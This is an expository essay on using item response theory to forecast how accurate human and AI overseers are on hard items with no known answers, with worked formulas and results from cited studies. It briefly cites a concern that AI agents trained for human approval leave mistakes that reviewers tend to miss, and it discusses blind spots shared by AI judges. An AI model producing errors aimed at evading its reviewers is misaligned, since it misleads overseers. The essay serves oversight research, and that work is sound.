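# Using item response theory to predict overseer error on hard items without known answers

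## The problem and the models used to address it

Item response theory is a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of whoever answers and the difficulty of the question. Psychometricians developed it for examinations. The same models can describe an overseer, a person or AI model that judges whether another AI's output is right, and so offer a way to forecast how often the overseer will be right on work that nobody can check.

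A laboratory might hire reviewers to check data analyses written by an AI system. It first gives them 100 items, each a question with the AI's analysis, and compares their verdicts (accept or reject) with correct verdicts it has established by other means. The reviewers get 90 right. They then move on to analyses so long or novel that nobody can establish the correct verdict, and the laboratory wants to know how far to trust the reviewers' verdicts on these.

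The reviewers' 90% score is an average over the items that happened to be in the test, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be on harder ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 items were easy, and the reviewers judged 76 of these correctly (95%) but only 14 of the 20 harder ones (70%). On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the same reviewers with the same skill would have scored about 83%. A second panel could also score 90% by judging 72 of the easy items and 18 of the hard ones correctly, with no drop in accuracy on the hard items. There is no reason to expect the two panels to be equally accurate on harder work, or to expect 90% from either.

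Accuracy tends to fall as tasks get harder, though unevenly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared language models as solvers of problems and as checkers of solutions, and found that they checked less accurately on the tasks they solved less often. Sudoku was comparatively easy to check, since filling in a grid can take a long search and checking a full one does not. For an overseer, the relevant difficulty is therefore how hard the output is to judge, which can differ from how hard the question is to answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that its 15 verifier models recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with problem difficulty. A single accuracy figure thus also depends on how many of the tested outputs were wrong.

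A known-answer item is one whose correct verdict someone has established independently of the overseer, and an unlabelled item is one where nobody has established it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made known-answer items by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, then ran the altered papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions of information. Litvak acknowledges that it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. If real errors are subtler, 71% overestimates the share the best system would catch, and we can't tell from the test by how much.

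The gap matters most where AI systems do work that people struggle to evaluate. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents take over research into making AI systems safe. They argue that much of this research lacks clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They also argue that training agents to win human approval makes their remaining mistakes more likely to be ones that reviewers miss. If that is right, outputs without known answers may be harder to judge than outputs with them, even where the questions look alike.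 Bowkis and colleagues also point out that nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Any estimate has to come from a model of how performance changes between tasks that people can evaluate and tasks that they can't.

### The three logistic models

The standard models all use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x increases and 0 as x decreases.

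The one-parameter model, equivalent to one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is

P = σ(θ − b)

where P is the chance of a correct verdict, θ (theta) is the overseer's ability and b is the item's difficulty. An overseer of ability 1 who faces an item of difficulty 2 has a chance of σ(−1) = 0.27. Over 100 items like it, that means about 27 correct verdicts. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly one half.

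Even this simple model corrects for the mix of items in a test. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) notes that a system scoring 70% on hard items can have a higher ability than one scoring 90% on easy items. With difficulties of 2 for the hard items and −2 for the easy ones, the one-parameter formula gives the first system an ability of about 2.8 and the second about 0.2.

The two-parameter model lets items differ in discrimination, a, which is how steeply the chance of a correct verdict rises with ability:

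P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5, the same overseer and item give σ(−1.5) = 0.18. An item with high discrimination separates overseers sharply if their abilities are near its difficulty, but hardly at all if they are far above or below it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, explains that two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates because their errors may fall on items with different discrimination.

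For a choice between accept and reject, 0.18 is an odd forecast, since an overseer who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, the chance of a correct verdict at very low ability:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With c = 0.5, the chance in the example becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59. The difficulty b is now the ability at which the chance is (1 + c)/2, here 0.75, which is halfway between the floor and certainty. The graph of this chance against ability is an S-shaped line called the item characteristic curve. Difficulty moves the curve sideways, discrimination changes its slope and the floor raises its lower end.

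A floor of 0.5 is an assumption. Van der Linden reports in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* that estimated floors in multiple-choice tests are usually slightly below one divided by the number of options, because people do not guess purely at random. An overseer facing errors that look persuasive could be right much less than half the time, and a model with its floor fixed at 0.5 cannot represent that.

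Older texts and software often insert a constant of 1.7 before a. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) includes it in an example with a = 1.12, b = 1.21, c = 0.12 and θ = 1, which gives a probability of 0.47. Without the constant, the probability is 0.51. van der Linden considers the constant a relic, and the formulas above leave it out, but anyone who borrows discrimination values needs to know which convention produced them.

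Researchers already apply these models to judges. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, formulate all three models for data labelling, treating the labellers as test takers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) presents the Rasch model, and an extension that accounts for each rater's severity, as tools for studying language models that grade other models' output.

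### A shared scale with no fixed zero

All three formulas use ability and difficulty only through the difference θ − b, so the two must be on the same scale. An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which an overseer's chance of a correct verdict is halfway between the floor and 1.

Verdicts cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, however many we collect, because different parameter values give the same forecasts. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the overseer at 1 moves to 6 and the item at 2 moves to 7, but the difference is still −1 and the forecast is still 0.59. If we instead double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination, a(θ − b) becomes 0.75 × (2 − 4), which is still −1.5.

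The usual convention sets the average ability in the tested group to 0 and the variance to 1, which ties the numbers to that group. The same overseer could have an ability above zero among novices and below zero among experts with no change in skill. Van der Linden explains that this is why values from separate studies can be compared only after common items or common test takers link them. Wallmark and Wiberg (2025), in *The Bit Scale*, add that even an uneven stretching of the ability scale leaves every probability unchanged, provided it preserves the order of abilities and the curves change to match. Such stretching keeps the ranking of overseers and each one's chance of success on each item, but not ratios, so "twice as hard" has no meaning on this scale. A forecast needs the chance of success, but any difficulty estimate for an unlabelled item must be on the same scale as the known-answer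 items to be usable.

### Three assumptions

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one ability accounts for performance on all the items. It fails if reviewer A catches statistical mistakes more often than reviewer B, but B catches programming mistakes more often than A. If the probability of success on every item rises with ability, a single number for each reviewer cannot reproduce both facts. Harris wrote that realistic tests seldom, if ever, meet the assumption. In practice, analysts accept one dominant ability if the smaller ones barely affect the estimates. This approximation may not hold on items much harder than the tested ones, because they may require skills that the easier items did not.

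Monotonicity is the assumption that the chance of a correct verdict never falls as ability rises. It would fail if, for example, novices rejected a flawed proof because they could not follow its advanced notation, while more competent reviewers followed it, missed the flaw and accepted the proof. Forecasting accuracy on harder items also requires assuming that a given overseer's chance of a correct verdict never rises as difficulty rises. The logistic formulas build in both assumptions, so a fitted curve will decline smoothly towards the floor as difficulty rises, whether or not real accuracy does.

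Local independence is the assumption that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict another. It fails when two items rely on the same faulty reference table, because a reviewer who trusts the table gets both wrong. It also fails when two AI overseers share a blind spot. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*, on a science test for medical school admission, lists overlapping content, similar answer formats and fatigue among the causes of dependence, and warns that dependence makes a test look more reliable than it is. AI overseers seem especially prone to this problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to contain correlated errors because the agents share weights and training data. The same reasoning applies to judges built on one model, so ten of them may provide far less evidence than ten independent judges would.

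### The missing difficulty

Items with known answers make it possible to estimate each overseer's ability, θ. Once someone has scored the overseers' verdicts on these items as correct or incorrect, software can search for the abilities and item parameters that best fit the scores. These parameters include each item's difficulty, since an item that able overseers often get wrong must be hard.

Overseers can give verdicts on an unlabelled item, but nobody can mark those verdicts, so the item's difficulty, b, can't be estimated in the usual way. The table shows how much the three-parameter forecast depends on b for an overseer of ability 1, with discrimination fixed at 1.5 and the floor at 0.5.

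| Difficulty of the item (b) | Forecast chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 52% |

On items of difficulty 0, this overseer looks much like the laboratory's reviewers. Even if θ were known exactly, the forecast could be anywhere from 91% to barely above 50%, depending on the unlabelled item's difficulty, which nobody has measured. The item's discrimination and floor are also unknown, and an evaluator usually has to borrow typical values from the known-answer items. In this example, borrowing those values adds less uncertainty than not knowing the difficulty. At a difficulty of 2, changing the discrimination from 0.8 to 2.5 moves the forecast only from 66% to 54%.

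Wullschleger and colleagues note that item response models commonly take the correct labels as given, and they compare the unlabelled case to a test whose answers are not yet known. Expert ratings of difficulty may not make up for the missing answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer verify reference answers. Difficulty labels also lose their meaning there, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one. The paper's method infers difficulty from outcomes, counting an answer as correct if rival models fail to prove it wrong. This proxy for the answer key works best in fields such as mathematics, where a wrong answer usually contains an error that someone can check on its own.

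An evaluator first gathers known-answer items over as wide a span of difficulties as possible, called the calibration range, has several overseers judge them and fits one of the logistic models to the results. The evaluator then estimates each unlabelled item's difficulty without an answer key, using the item's content, the results of other respondents or the disagreement among overseers. The evaluator places that estimate on the fitted scale and reads the forecast off the curve, with less confidence the further the item lies beyond the calibration range. Before relying on the forecast, the evaluator checks the model's assumptions and tests the whole method on hard known-answer items, keeping their answers hidden until the forecasts are made.

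## Fitting the model on items with known answers

Fitting starts with a table that has one row per overseer and one column per known-answer item. Each cell is 1 if the overseer's verdict on that item was right and 0 if it was wrong. Before filling in the table, the evaluator has to decide what counts as an item, which overseers to include, how many of them judge each item, and how to score their verdicts.

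### Items, panel and scoring

An item is most naturally a question paired with one output, because the overseer judges the output. If the item were the question alone, a correct data analysis and an analysis of the same data with a subtle error in its last step would have to share one difficulty. A question with several outputs can supply several items, but verdicts on them are likely to be dependent, because an overseer who misunderstands the question may misjudge all its outputs.

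The panel should include the overseers whose accuracy the laboratory wants to forecast, along with weaker and stronger ones. If all the overseers have nearly equal ability, their answers show how often people of that ability judge an item correctly, but almost nothing about how that chance changes with ability. The items should also vary in difficulty. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) describes proficiency tests in which 300 to 500 people each judge eleven or twelve fingerprint comparisons. Most participants score 100%, so the results can't separate experts from novices.

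AI models are inexpensive panel members, but their errors are often correlated, so fifteen models seldom amount to fifteen independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten judges with a correlation ρ of 0.95 are worth about one independent judge. This estimate is too pessimistic for item response theory, because some of the correlation arises from differences in item difficulty, which the item response model already accounts for. But if the whole panel shares a blind spot, its verdicts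 alone can't distinguish that blind spot from real difficulty.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, left out near-duplicate models, so no two of their 114 models had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question many times may reduce noise but adds no independent respondents. Repetition is therefore no substitute for a larger panel.

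A panel of models also measures how hard items are for models, which can differ from how hard they are for people. The tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.50 between difficulties estimated from people and those estimated from neural networks on two language tasks. Those networks were far weaker than current models, so the figures may be out of date. Still, a laboratory that wants to forecast the accuracy of human reviewers should put human reviewers on the panel.

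AI overseers can usually judge every item, but fifteen people each reviewing all 300 data analyses would have to write 4,500 reviews. The evaluator can instead give people subsets that overlap, and the model adjusts for how hard each person's items were. Luby and colleagues fitted the one-parameter model to an FBI study in which 169 fingerprint examiners each judged about 100 of 744 pairs of prints, so each pair was judged by about 23 examiners on average. Examiners who scored between 94% and 96% received noticeably different ability estimates, partly because some had judged harder pairs.

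Scoring is harder when overseers can decline to answer. In the FBI study, 4,907 of 17,121 responses were "inconclusive". Luby and colleagues treated these as missing, as if examiners had skipped pairs at random. This overstates the ability of an overseer who answers only when sure, because the hard items that would have produced errors drop out. Surprisingly, counting inconclusive responses as wrong generally raises ability estimates, because more of the items then look difficult. For a forecast, the scoring should match how inconclusive verdicts are handled in use. If they send the output to another reviewer, the laboratory needs to forecast both how often the overseer will decline and how accurate the remaining verdicts will be.

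Some AI judges give a score, say from 1 to 5, instead of accepting or rejecting. The evaluator can convert the scores to accept or reject with a cut-off, or use a graded-response model, which has a threshold for each score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded-response model to test whether seven AI judges are consistent. In this model θ is the quality of the output being judged, and the chance of a score of at least k is σ(α(θ − β_k)). Each wording of the judge's prompt has its own slope α and thresholds β. The researchers added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the prompts and checked how much the measurements changed. No judge passed their tests of stability and precision on every criterion, and judges of images were especially sensitive to wording. An AI overseer is therefore best defined as a model with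 a particular prompt, and a new prompt may need a new calibration. These tests don't use known answers, so a judge can pass them and still be consistently wrong.

### Separate curves for correct and flawed outputs

An overseer who accepts every response is right about all the correct ones and wrong about all the incorrect ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore estimates each judge's accuracy separately on correct and incorrect responses.

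Real judges can come close to accepting everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI judges on programming feedback for 366 incorrect high school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. A judge that recognised 96% of valid outputs and 25% of invalid ones would score 89% overall on a test where 90% of outputs were valid, but 39% on a test where 20% were valid. The imbalance is milder in *SLMJury* (2026), where 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors were cases of accepting a wrong answer.

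A single ability estimate can hide this pattern. In the analysis by Luby and colleagues, one fingerprint examiner had declared a match between prints from different people but received a relatively high ability estimate because of a low rate of missed matches. In a criminal case, the false match could be far more serious than a missed one.

Fitting the model twice, once to the correct outputs and once to the flawed ones, gives each overseer two abilities. Each forecast then includes both the chance of accepting the output if it is correct and the chance of rejecting it if it is flawed. These chances can respond differently to difficulty, and a single curve would hide that difference by averaging them.

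Fitting separate curves for correct and flawed outputs also lets each curve have its own floor. Suppose an overseer can't tell correct outputs from flawed ones on very hard items and accepts 80% of them out of habit. This overseer will be right on 80% of the correct outputs and 20% of the flawed ones, so the two curves need floors of 0.8 and 0.2. A floor of 0.5 for both curves is right only if the overseer accepts half of the outputs that are too hard to judge.

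The drawback is that each fit has only part of the data. The laboratory also can't combine the two forecasts into one accuracy figure without assuming what share of the unlabelled outputs is flawed.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties

Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and an overseer judges the two easier ones correctly and the hardest one wrongly. The likelihood of an ability value θ is the probability of this pattern if the overseer's ability were θ. Under the one-parameter model, the likelihood at θ = 0 is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.32. It is 0.47 at θ = 1 and 0.42 at θ = 2. The likelihood peaks at about θ = 1.2, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of this overseer's ability.

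In practice the difficulties are also unknown. Takayama and Shimizu describe a procedure that starts from rough values for the abilities and item parameters, improves the abilities while holding the item parameters fixed, then improves the item parameters while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the values settle. The calculation relies on local independence when it multiplies probabilities across items and overseers.

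Likelihood alone gives no finite ability estimate when the overseer's verdicts are all correct or all wrong. If the overseer had judged all three items correctly, a higher ability would always fit better. A prior, which is a probability distribution chosen in advance for the values a parameter might plausibly take, keeps the estimate finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate for three correct verdicts is about 1.1.

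The choice of prior usually matters little where data are plentiful, but it can determine the estimates for the hardest items. Suppose fifteen overseers of ability 0 all misjudge an item. A prior with standard deviation 1 puts its difficulty at 1.9, while a prior with standard deviation 2 puts it at 3.0. With the same verdicts, an overseer of ability 1 would have a predicted 28% chance of judging a similar item correctly under the first prior and 12% under the second. To extend the calibration range to harder items, the evaluator needs hard items that at least some of the panel judge correctly.

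Setting the average ability to zero fixes the scale, so the software can report a standard error for each estimate. In the one-parameter model, a verdict with probability P of being correct adds P(1 − P) to the information about both the overseer and the item. The standard error of each estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of its total information. A verdict adds the most information, 0.25, when P is one half.

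With fifteen overseers and 300 items, each ability is estimated from 300 verdicts and each difficulty from only 15. The standard error is at best about 0.12 for an ability and 0.52 for a difficulty. Difficulty estimates are less precise for hard items. If every overseer has a 10% chance of success on an item, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.86. Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise but does little to improve the estimate of any one item's difficulty. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items.

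Examinations, by contrast, usually have many people and few questions. Psychometricians developed the standard methods for human testing, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from those conditions. One departure is the shortage of respondents, and another is that the abilities of AI models need not follow the bell curve that many fitting methods assume.

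### Choosing a model for ten to twenty overseers

Such a panel is tiny by psychometric standards. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* cites a common rule of thumb that almost all item response models need at least about 500 respondents. The one-parameter model is a disputed exception. Its early advocates used it with fewer than 50 students, but later researchers questioned how stable the results were.

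The two-parameter model has to estimate both a difficulty and a discrimination from each item's ten to twenty verdicts. *Estimability before accuracy* shows in simulations that even 40 examinees can be too few. The true discriminations went no higher than about 2, but the largest estimate in each simulated test averaged 5.77, and many runs produced no usable solution. With 200 examinees, the largest estimate averaged 2.64 and nearly all runs succeeded. Very low discriminations also make difficulty hard to estimate. The software in effect divides by discrimination to calculate difficulty, so when discrimination is close to zero, a small error can change the difficulty estimate enormously.

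Estimating a separate floor for each item is harder still. It also wrongly attributes the floor to the items if it comes from an overseer's habit of accepting or rejecting. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* simulated people who differed in how they guessed, then fitted a three-parameter model that assigned guessing to the items. Even with 500 people taking a six-item test, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.45, nearly all of it from bias that made items look easier than they were.

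With ten to twenty overseers, it is sensible to start with the one-parameter model, or a version with one discrimination and one floor for a whole group of items. Even with data from 114 models, Land and Bikel began by estimating a single discrimination for each part of a benchmark and fixing the floor at the chance rate. A shared discrimination is unrealistic, because some items surely separate overseers better than others, but fifteen verdicts per item are too few to identify those items reliably. Strong priors can make the two-parameter model run on a small panel, but the discriminations will then mostly reflect the priors.

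### Seventeen language models as graders

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, fitted a one-parameter model to a panel of about this size. Their overseers were 17 fairly small open-weight language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The items were students' short answers from the datasets SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics. Each model received the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and labelled the student's answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the domain. A verdict counted as right if it matched the experts' label.

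Many student answers belonged to the same question, so the researchers added a term to the one-parameter model:

P = σ(θ − b + u)

Here u is a separate adjustment for each grader on each question. It lets a grader be unusually good or bad at everything to do with, say, one circuit diagram, without changing that grader's general ability. Penalties that act like priors pull all the values towards zero, and the penalty on u is five times as strong as those on ability and difficulty.

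The researchers also centred both the abilities and the difficulties on zero, although the scale needs only one of these constraints. Centring both forces the average gap between ability and difficulty to be zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between graders, but it could distort a forecast, which depends on that gap.

Two checks tested how well the fit had estimated the values. For the recovery check, Cong and colleagues used the fitted model to generate artificial verdicts, refitted the model to them, and compared the new estimates with the values used to generate the verdicts. Over ten rounds, the correlation was above 0.99 for ability and about 0.90 for difficulty. This shows that the estimation works if the model is true, but it doesn't test whether the model is true.

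The split-half check used the real verdicts. Grader abilities estimated from two random halves of the student answers correlated at 0.996 on SciEntsBank and 0.994 on Beetle. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the panel, with only eight or nine graders in each, correlated at 0.791 and 0.786. The standard correction for halving a test suggests a reliability of about 0.88 for the full panel of 17. That is good enough to sort answers into broad bands of difficulty, but the difficulty estimate for any single answer is still rough.

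Cong and colleagues then sorted the student answers into fifths by estimated difficulty and measured each grader's accuracy in each fifth. Accuracy fell from every fifth to the next harder one, at very different rates for different graders. These are the results for five of the models on SciEntsBank:

| Grader | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 16.6% |
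| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 2.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate overall than OpenChat-3.5 but much less accurate on the hardest fifth of answers. A one-parameter model can't reproduce this except through the question adjustments, because it gives the grader with higher ability a better chance of being right at every difficulty. An evaluator who forecast from ability alone would have picked the wrong grader for the hard answers. The rate at which each grader's accuracy fell as difficulty rose was fairly consistent across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.84.

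On Beetle, even the best grader, OpenChat-3.5, fell from 67.2% on the second-hardest fifth to 12.9% on the hardest. Picking one of the five labels at random gives 20%, so all the graders in the table did worse than chance on the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank.

The method itself causes part of this shortfall. An answer was in the hardest fifth because these same graders had labelled it wrongly. If all 17 graders picked labels at random and every answer were equally hard, some answers would still get fewer correct labels by chance. If we then sorted the answers by their number of correct labels, accuracy would be about 8% in the lowest fifth and about 34% in the highest.

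Luck can't explain the whole decline, since the two halves of the panel largely agreed on which answers were hard. As difficulty rose, graders also increasingly chose "partially correct" for answers that deserved another label, which can push accuracy below chance without any sorting effect. To separate the two causes, an evaluator can estimate difficulty from one half of the panel and measure accuracy on the other half. The decline would probably still appear but be less steep.

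### Wrong answer keys

Agreement between halves of a panel doesn't prove that an item is hard, because if the answer key is wrong, overseers in both halves will lose the point for judging the item correctly.

Wrong answer keys do the most damage at the hard end of the scale. Suppose a panel gives accept-or-reject verdicts on 1,000 items and is right 90% of the time, but 20 of the items have the wrong key. On those 20 items the panel will appear to be right only 10% of the time, so they will rank among the hardest. An overall error rate of 2% in the keys could therefore affect a large share of the 50 items that seem hardest, which matter most for any extension to harder work. The fitted curve will fall too steeply, and the most able overseers will lose the most credit because they disagree with wrong keys most often.

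Item response theory can help find items with bad keys. Lalor and colleagues suggest looking for low discrimination, since success on an item with a bad key shouldn't depend on ability in the normal way. Land and Bikel developed a sharper test and applied it to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the task is to choose the better response to a prompt, which is close to an overseer's task. The other three contain factual multiple-choice questions.

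Their four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d, the chance that an extremely able model will match the key:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

They first estimated the abilities of their 114 models from 16,300 items on which success broadly followed the models' overall ranking. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0. More able models match the answer key more often in the first version and less often in the second, so the key is suspect if the second version fits better.

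The test flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could assess. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, compared with 72.5% when items were ranked by low discrimination. In the chat questions of the RM-Bench benchmark, the test flagged 15% of the easy version and 32% of the hard version. Many bad answer keys came from mechanical rules used to build the benchmark or from errors copied from older datasets.

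Land and Bikel could not have experts recheck 20,000 items, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge which answer keys were wrong, given arguments from strong models on both sides. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the strong models could still share an error. A manual review also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when the item was a matter of taste.

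The test is weaker with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. With 7 models, counting how many disagreed with the key did slightly better, at 75%. A laboratory with 15 overseers can still use the test to decide which keys to recheck first.

Flagged items should not be deleted automatically. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and other experts checked, and Land and Bikel assumed its keys were right. The test still flagged six of the 165 questions. Weaker models answered these six almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key could produce the same pattern of verdicts, so someone has to check the item itself. If the key is right, the item should stay in the calibration set, because it shows that more capable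 overseers can do worse, and removing it would make the fitted curve look more trustworthy than it is.

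## Estimating the difficulty of unlabelled items from their content or from other respondents

Without an answer key, an evaluator has to infer an item's difficulty from something other than the overseers' scores on it. One option is to learn which features make known-answer items hard and look for them in the unlabelled items. Another is to use responses from a panel of language models or simulated examinees, or an expert's rating of how hard the item looks. Most of the evidence on both options comes from exam questions and tasks for AI agents, so it concerns how hard a question is to answer. How hard an output is to judge may be even less predictable.

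### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

The classical method is the linear logistic test model. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, it uses existing items to estimate how much each cognitive operation adds to difficulty, then predicts the difficulty of new items that need the same operations. It replaces b in the one-parameter model with a weighted sum:

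b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q records how much of a feature the item has, and each w is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds. If the items are data analyses, q₁ might be the number of steps, and q₂ might be 1 if the analysis makes a causal claim and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of w₀ = −1, w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.8, an analysis with four steps and a causal claim has a difficulty of −1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1. One with ten steps and a causal claim has a difficulty of 2.8. If no known-answer analysis had more than five steps, the estimate of 2.8 depends on the untested assumption that each step beyond the fifth also adds 0.3.

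This model suits a small panel. If fifteen overseers each judge 300 items, all 4,500 verdicts go toward estimating three weights instead of 300 separate difficulties. However, the model assumes that the features completely determine difficulty, so it assigns the same difficulty to any two items with the same features. An ordinary regression of previously estimated difficulties on the features drops that assumption and includes an error term for variation the features don't explain.

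The features may miss much of what makes an item hard for an overseer. How hard a flawed analysis is to judge depends on the flaw. A wrong sign in the headline result is easier to catch than an unjustified assumption in the ninth step. The evaluator can record the kind of flaw as a feature on known-answer items, but nobody knows whether an unlabelled item has a flaw, so the prediction can use only what is visible in every output. Analyses with obvious and subtle flaws then get the same predicted difficulty if they look alike in other respects.

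### Why predictions understate the hardest items

Suppose we measure an item's true difficulty b in standard deviations from the average known-answer item, and combine the features into a score x standardized the same way. If x and b have a correlation of r, the prediction of b with the smallest squared error is r × x. Items of true difficulty b have an average score of r × b, so their average predicted difficulty is r² × b.

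With a correlation of 0.5, items that are truly 3 standard deviations above the mean score 1.5 on average. The regression halves this again, to a prediction of 0.75. The table shows the result for other correlations and the forecast for the overseer of ability 1 from the earlier examples (discrimination 1.5, floor 0.5). This overseer's true chance of a correct verdict on these items is 52%.

| Correlation between features and difficulty | Average prediction for items of difficulty 3 | Forecast chance of a correct verdict at that prediction |
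|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 1.47 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 55% |

The regression is still unbiased in the usual sense. The known-answer items with a prediction of 0.75 have true difficulties that average 0.75. Few of them have a difficulty of 3, and easier items with the same prediction balance those out. But if the evaluator applies the regression to a group in which very hard items are common, its predictions will be too low on average.

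Suppose the unlabelled items are on average 2 standard deviations harder than the known-answer items. If they are harder only because they have more of the measured features, and the weights still hold, the average prediction will correctly be 2. If the features reflect difficulty as loosely as they do among the known-answer items, the average prediction will be 0.5. If the items are harder for reasons unrelated to the features, the average prediction will be 0. The evaluator can't determine which case applies from results on the known-answer items. The third case is a real possibility if, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, training for human approval leaves behind mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

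Scaling up the predictions doesn't solve the problem. Dividing them by r² would give items of difficulty 3 an average prediction of 3, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would also double the typical error for a single item, from 0.87 standard deviations to 1.73. That is worse than predicting average difficulty for every item, which gives a typical error of 1. The correction also assumes that the correlation is the same among the harder items.

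### How well predictions work on exams

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) studies questions from the US licensing exams for physicians and physician assistants. It reports that earlier attempts to predict difficulty from the text did poorly. In a 2024 competition on 667 retired questions from the physicians' exam, 17 teams submitted 43 sets of predictions. The winning set had a rank correlation of 0.25 with actual difficulty and a typical error of 0.299, against 0.311 for always predicting the average. An earlier model with 12,038 questions reached a correlation of only 0.32, so more data hardly helped.

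This may be because exam writers follow guidelines against padding, misleading details and accidental clues, which removes much of the surface variation that could reveal difficulty. AI outputs may pose a similar problem, because a wrong analysis can be as fluent and tidy as a right one.

Xiong and colleagues instead had six open-weight language models pick which of two questions would be harder for examinees. Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and they showed the models every pair in both orders. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question a score s so that the probability of question i being judged harder than question j is σ(s_i − s_j). This is the one-parameter formula with a second question in place of the overseer. In the training data, scores from the best model's comparisons correlated with true difficulty at 0.42 on the physicians' exam and 0.44 on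 the other exam, while its direct ratings from 0 to 100 correlated at 0.35 and 0.41. Using 10 to 15 comparisons per question worked nearly as well as using 40.

The best combinations of comparisons, model answers and simple text features reached rank correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 on held-out questions. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model, reached 0.443 and 0.488 by rating each question once. These are large improvements on 0.25, but at such correlations a question whose true difficulty is 3 standard deviations above the mean would, on average, be predicted to be only about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations above it.

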